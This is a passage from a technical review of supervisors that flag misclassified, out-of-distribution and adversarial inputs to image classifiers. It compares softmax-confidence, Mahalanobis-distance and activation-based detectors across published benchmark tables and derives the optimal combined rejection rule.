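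| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 53% | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 71% | 0.96 |

The probabilities are misleading if taken literally, since the digit classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%. But confidence was usually even higher for correct predictions, and a supervisor needs only that difference to flag likely errors.

A supervisor with a high AUROC can still reject many correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 0.43, far better than the 0.05 a random score would get. Even at 0.43, a supervisor often has to reject several correct predictions for each mistake it catches.

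### Have later detectors done better?

FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, tested the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer. The table compares it with MSP on the same transformer, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results. It shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Familiar data | Test | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
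| CIFAR-10 | ordinary images | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | ordinary images | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| Wildlife photographs | species left out of training | 267 | 360 |

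MSP is better in every row except two of the rows with new classes. That fits the two-feature example, because corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties still belong to known classes, and the network can confuse them with other known classes.

Methods designed to predict mistakes didn't consistently beat MSP either. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. With a convolutional network, it did slightly better than MSP on CIFAR-10 (5.3 compared with 5.6) but much worse on the wildlife photographs (143 compared with 62). Averaging the softmax outputs of 50 runs with randomly disabled units often improved on plain MSP, which needs only one run.

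The group also found a rounding error that can make MSP look worse than it is. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the highest probability to exactly 1 when its logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, so all such predictions tie for the lowest anomaly score. On CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of the transformer's predictions and lowered the error AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. The area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.95 to 3.48, which would have made the Mahalanobis distance look better than MSP. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax. Researchers who report a gain over MSP on an accurate network should say whether they used either fix.

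### Adding a distance to softmax

Combining distance with softmax should help if distance contains information that softmax lacks. *ShiftGuard* tested this in 2026 with a ResNet-18 that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its distance score measures how far the penultimate activations lie from the average for the predicted class. It combined this score with the softmax score using a logistic regression fitted on 1,000 images, 76 of which the network had misclassified.

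| Score | Error AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 |
| Distance | 0.822 |

Adding the distance made the ranking worse. According to the paper, logistic regression fits the probabilities of error and doesn't directly optimise their order. Another likely reason is that most predictions have an MSP close to 1 and an entropy close to 0. Tiny differences in these values still help to rank mistakes, but even a small weight on the distance can overwhelm them.

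The study also set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. It computed upper confidence bounds on that rate for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size, chosen to hold for all of them together with 95% confidence. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-score combination accepted 80.6%. Both had an error rate of about 2%.

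With 250 images, no threshold on distance alone or on the three-score combination met the requirement, because the bound is strict. A threshold has to accept at least 171 of the 250 images if all the accepted predictions are correct, or about 220 if one is wrong, and no threshold qualifies if two are wrong. A score can therefore easily fail if it ranks even one mistake among the most typical images.

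These results come from one training run and a deliberately simple distance, which ignored correlations between features and scaled each feature by its spread across all classes combined. The study also used one threshold for every class, so it doesn't rule out a gain from class-specific statistics or thresholds.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. It compared two ways to detect false answers: classifiers trained on hidden activations, and the probabilities the models gave their own words. The probabilities worked better in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, but the activations had the advantage of being available before the model produced any text.

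### Three monitors of hidden activations

Johnsen and Remonato built their supervisor specifically to detect familiar inputs that the network misclassifies. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class, and they fitted it without any examples of failure. On handwritten digits, the network made 196 mistakes in 10,000 predictions. The best version of the supervisor rejected 117 of those mistakes (60%) and 526 correct predictions (5.4%), so about 18% of the predictions it rejected were wrong.

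Johnsen and Remonato chose that version's significance level on the same test images, which makes the result slightly optimistic. Combining all layers with Fisher's method caught 83% of the mistakes at a 5% significance level but rejected about 13% of the correct predictions.

The study doesn't compare the supervisor with MSP. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's work, MSP detected the errors of a digit classifier with a similar error rate at an AUROC of 0.97. If the scores of correct and wrong predictions were both normally distributed with the same spread, MSP would catch about 85% of mistakes at a false rejection rate of 5.4%. This comparison is rough because the networks differ and real scores aren't normal, but it gives little reason to expect that the distance would have detected mistakes better than MSP.

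On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network was only 49% accurate, and the supervisor did no better than random guessing. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations for cars and ships, mistakes were scattered among the correct predictions, whereas in the plot for the digits 1 and 8 they were mostly near the edge. Johnsen and Remonato suggest also comparing each input with every other class, or modelling the activations of wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Either change would give the supervisor information it lacks about rival classes.

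Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, propose a method that includes this information. Their method, MACS, works in four steps:

1. At each monitored layer, it compresses the layer's input to the directions that the layer's weights use most.
2. It groups the compressed inputs into clusters without using their labels.
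3. It estimates how strongly each cluster is associated with each class, which turns every layer into a rough classifier.
4. It puts the class estimates from all layers into a table and compares this with the typical table for the predicted class.

For example, three successive layers might typically give cats a 40%, 70% and 95% probability of belonging to the class "cat". If a new input gets 30%, 20% and 90%, with most of the rest going to "dog", MACS can detect the disagreement in the middle layer even if the final answer is a confident "cat". Unlike a plain distance, the table also shows which other class the input resembles.

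MACS learns what is typical from ordinary labelled images and needs no examples of failure. Some rival methods do need them, including the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector and Rel-U, which uses correct and incorrect validation predictions to learn which combinations of softmax probabilities indicate a mistake. Capelli and colleagues also compared MACS with MSP, with Doctor (another softmax score) and with Feature Squeezing, which checks whether filtering an image changes the prediction. They report that MACS outperformed existing methods on misclassified, OOD and adversarial inputs, using a fraction of the computation. These results come from the developers of MACS and cover two networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer.

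In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trained a monitor directly on failures. The monitor treats the activations at five points in a ResNet-50 as signals and describes each one by its frequencies, its patterns at different scales and simple statistics such as the mean. A small neural network then predicts whether the classification is wrong. Arunan trained this network first on ordinary mistakes, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally on adversarial ones.

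In detecting ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, the method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.505 for MSP and 0.327 for the Mahalanobis distance. But the three training runs behind that average scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of them did no better than chance.

The MSP result is even harder to accept. Its AUROC of 0.505 is no better than chance, but Hendrycks and Gimpel, Jaeger and colleagues, and *ShiftGuard* all found values of 0.92 to 0.94 for convolutional networks on the same dataset. Arunan's network was 94% accurate, so it shouldn't have been an exception. The comparison probably contains an error. Against a normal MSP result, the monitor would have been better in only one of its three runs. Removing one of the two frequency-based descriptions also raised the first run's AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, which doesn't support the idea that frequencies are what reveal mistakes.

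### Class-specific thresholds on softmax outputs

Class-specific thresholds can be set from softmax outputs, without hidden activations. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) average the softmax outputs of each class's correct predictions and measure how far a new output lies from the average for its predicted class. The threshold for each class is the smallest distance at which a wrong prediction has occurred, so the method needs known mistakes in every class. It rejects any prediction at or beyond the threshold.

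This distance is close to a rescaled MSP. If a class's average softmax output puts almost 100% on that class, and the network gives the class probability $p$ on a new input, the distance lies between about $1.05\,(1-p)$ and $1.41\,(1-p)$ with ten classes. For a given $p$, the distance is largest when all the remaining probability goes to one other class, so it gives extra weight to inputs between two classes.

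The group intended the thresholds to make accepted predictions 100% accurate. They achieve this on the mistakes used to set them, but not necessarily on new ones. If a class has $m$ known mistakes and the next one is exchangeable with them, its chance of being closer than all the others is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

With nine known mistakes, the supervisor would accept one new mistake in ten on average. A single ambiguous or mislabelled image can also make the threshold for its class so strict that it rejects many correct predictions.

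Sikar and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits (98.5% accurate) and a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 (99.0%). The distances of correct and wrong predictions overlapped considerably on the training digits but less on the test digits. They aimed to show that the method behaves consistently on both networks. They didn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds, which would require comparing them with a single threshold on the same distance.

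### Adversarial inputs

An attack can push an input's activations well past the boundary between two classes. In the two-feature example, suppose an attack moves a dog to (−1, 3). The log-odds for "cat" are then 12, compared with 8 for a typical cat, so the softmax output is more confident than it is for about 84% of real cats. But the squared distance from the cats is 10, which exceeds the limit of 5.99. Distance from the predicted class can therefore detect attacks that the margin misses.

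Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a linear classifier to separate correct predictions from failures, using penultimate activations and sorted softmax probabilities, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*. The table gives the AUROC for separate classifiers, each trained and tested on one type of failure. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change to the input that alters the prediction.

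| Failures | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, trained classifier | Tiny ImageNet, MSP | Tiny ImageNet, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| OOD scenes | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.994 |
| Corrupted images | 0.945 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.994 |
| FGSM attacks | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Carlini–Wagner attacks | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.967 |
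| PGD attacks | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Activations added little or nothing on ordinary mistakes, even though the classifier was trained on examples of them. They helped much more with the other failures.

Gorbett and Blanchard report that the network gave PGD images probabilities of almost 100%, higher than for correctly classified images. MSP's AUROC of 0.999 on PGD therefore seems to measure how well high probabilities, rather than low ones, identify attacks. A supervisor that rejects low probabilities would accept nearly all of these attacks.

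In another test, Gorbett and Blanchard excluded PGD attacks and kept only failures with an MSP above 0.99999. As expected, MSP was almost useless on these (0.513), but the trained classifier reached 0.922. The activations therefore contained information about these failures that MSP lacked.

Training on failures helps less with types that were not in the training data. Leaving FGSM attacks out of training lowered the AUROC on them from 0.999 to 0.822. The drops were smaller for house numbers (1.000 to 0.987) and corrupted images (0.998 to 0.952). The range monitor TERMon, which learns only from ordinary images, missed most PGD and FGSM attacks.

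Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024), in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, use a different record of what happens inside the network. For each input, they calculate how much each pixel contributes to each logit, given which units are active. This gives a matrix with one row per class, and each row adds up to that class's logit. For example, if an image has two pixels that contribute 7 and 3 to the cat logit, the logit is 10. Another image could reach the same logit with 1 and 9.

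The detector records the mean and spread of every entry for each class. For a new image, it counts how many of the entries that hardly vary within the predicted class exceed a small limit. It rejects the prediction if this count is too low compared with the counts for ordinary images, using the same cut-off for all classes.

The experiments used fully connected networks, small images of handwritten digits and clothing, and 21 kinds of attack. The table gives results for four of the networks. The one-pixel attack and Pixle both alter individual pixels.

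| Network | FGSM caught (%) | PGD caught (%) | One-pixel caught (%) | Pixle caught (%) | Ordinary images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 5 layers of 500 units | 100 | 100 | 79 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 1,000 units | 98 | 96 | 89 | 21 | 22.3 |
| Clothing, 2 layers of 10,000 units | 100 | 87 | 74 | 33 | 28.3 |
| Clothing, 5 layers of 10,000 units | 99 | 99 | 83 | 0 | 0.8 |

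Leblanc and colleagues chose each network's settings by weighing detection of these attacks against false rejections, and they acknowledge that finding good settings requires adversarial examples. The results are therefore optimistic, yet two networks still reject more than a fifth of ordinary images. The tables also don't compare the method with any other detector, so they can't support the paper's suggestion that its matrices work better than softmax outputs.

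Attackers who know how a detector works can often weaken it, so results against attacks designed without that knowledge are best treated as an upper limit on how well it performs.

### Why one score seldom does both jobs

The best rule for rejecting both mistakes and OOD inputs needs two quantities. Suppose a rejection costs $c$, accepting a misclassified familiar input costs 1 and accepting an OOD input costs $C$. Let $p$ be the probability that the prediction is correct if the input is familiar, and let $r$ be the odds that the input is OOD rather than familiar. Comparing the average costs of accepting and rejecting gives the rule to reject when

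$$(1-p) + (C-c)\,r > c$$

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that the optimal rule has this linear form, combining the expected error on familiar data with the likelihood ratio of familiar and OOD inputs. The table uses $c = 0.1$ and $C = 1$.

| Input | $1-p$ | $r$ | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.019 | accept |
| Between two classes | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.409 | reject |
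| Confident but unfamiliar | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.451 | reject |
| Slightly doubtful in both respects | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.114 | reject |

MSP estimates $p$, so on its own it misses the third input. A perfect OOD score would give $r$ but miss the second input. Narasimhan and colleagues show that a standard score for either task alone can be inadequate for the combined task. They propose estimating both quantities and using them in the optimal rule.

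*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes using two scores with separate thresholds, and the last input shows a weakness of this approach. Suppose the supervisor rejects an input if $1-p$ exceeds 0.1 or $r$ exceeds 0.11, the points at which each quantity alone would justify rejection. It then accepts this input because neither value exceeds its threshold, even though the two together justify rejection.

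The Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) instead multiplies a softmax score by a factor that grows with a second anomaly score $t$:

$$s = (1-p)\left(1 + e^{\,b(t-a)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the MSP, and the constants $a$ and $b$ come from the values of $t$ on familiar data. For most familiar inputs, $t$ is well below $a$ and the factor is close to 1, so their ranking by MSP hardly changes. For the toy network's teapot, with an MSP of 0.997, a factor of 55 would raise the score from 0.003 to about 0.16. But if the network is almost completely certain, $1-p$ is so small that even a very large factor may not raise the score enough to reject the input. The optimal rule adds the two terms, so it can reject an unfamiliar input however confident the network is. Franc and colleagues describe SIRC as suboptimal.

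The optimal rule is hard to use because $r$ depends on which OOD inputs will arrive and how often. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about those inputs, no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone, however much of it there is. Their method, POSCOD, also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, which a designer could collect while the system is running.

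If $p$ and $r$ are known exactly, the same rule applies to every class. Class-specific statistics and thresholds can still help a supervisor estimate $r$, but they don't supply the missing information about $p$, which depends on how close the input is to other classes.
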